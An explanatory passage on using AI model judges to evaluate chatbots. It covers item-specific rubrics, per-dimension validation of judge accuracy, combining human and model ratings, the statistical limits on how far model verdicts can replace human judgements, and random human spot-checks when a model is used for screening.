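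An open-ended request rarely has one complete reference answer, but it can have its own rubric. For the pan of eggs, the rubric could require the response to identify menemen and say to stir the eggs into the sauce, and could tell the judge to ignore headings and serving tips. The judge would then not need to recognise the dish, and would be less likely to reward responses for sounding like the reference. But the rubric could miss good qualities its writer didn't think of. In the experiment described earlier, lawyers separated better documents from worse ones less reliably when they used detailed criteria than when they simply compared the documents.

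A developer can measure how much item-specific rubrics help a model judge by running the judge on the same human-labelled sample with and without them. Suppose that on 100 pairs, adding the rubrics corrects 14 wrong verdicts but makes 4 correct ones wrong. Accuracy then rises by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18. The rubric writers should not see the responses first, or they may write criteria that fit only those responses.

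### When to use a model and when to use people

Model judges are most safely used to detect large differences between chatbots. In *ProBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 65.8% of comparisons with the baseline, and the weakest chatbot won 3.5%. A judge's moderate preference for length or style could not plausibly reverse that order, but it could easily reverse a small lead such as Ming-Lite-Omni's 0.022 points.

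Developers also need to validate each dimension separately. When Hong and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human ratings of news summaries, it matched people's preferences 85.1% of the time on consistency with the article, 72.8% on fluency, 67.1% on relevance and 64.2% on coherence. The average of 72.3% would have overstated its reliability on coherence and understated it on consistency. The consistency result also may not carry over to checking a description against a photo.

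When two chatbots are closely matched, a developer can combine human and model judgments. Suppose people judge 100 of 1,000 pairs and prefer chatbot A in 51% of them. The model judge rates A higher in 57% of the same pairs and in 59% of all 1,000. The sample was apparently slightly unfavourable to A, so the developer raises the human figure by part of the two-point difference. The model judge's bias towards A affects both of its figures, so it largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

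This saves less human work than one might expect. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, n human judgements become worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human judgements, even with unlimited verdicts from the model. For choices between two responses that each win about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. With 80% agreement, ρ is 0.6, and 100 human judgements are worth at most 156. With 90% agreement, they are worth up to 278. A developer that needs the precision of 1,000 human judgements therefore can't get it from 100 and a judge of this quality.

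Human annotators should still do the rating when the models being compared are close in quality, when the answer depends on small details in a picture, or when the model judge has failed validation on the dimension being rated.

A less accurate model judge can still be useful for screening, as long as people also check some of the responses it accepts. Suppose it accepts 850 of 1,000 recipes and sends the other 150 to a cook. If the cook also reads 200 of the 850, chosen at random, and finds none for the wrong dish, probably fewer than 1.5% of the accepted recipes have that error. If the cook finds three or four, that would be a reason to read the rest.
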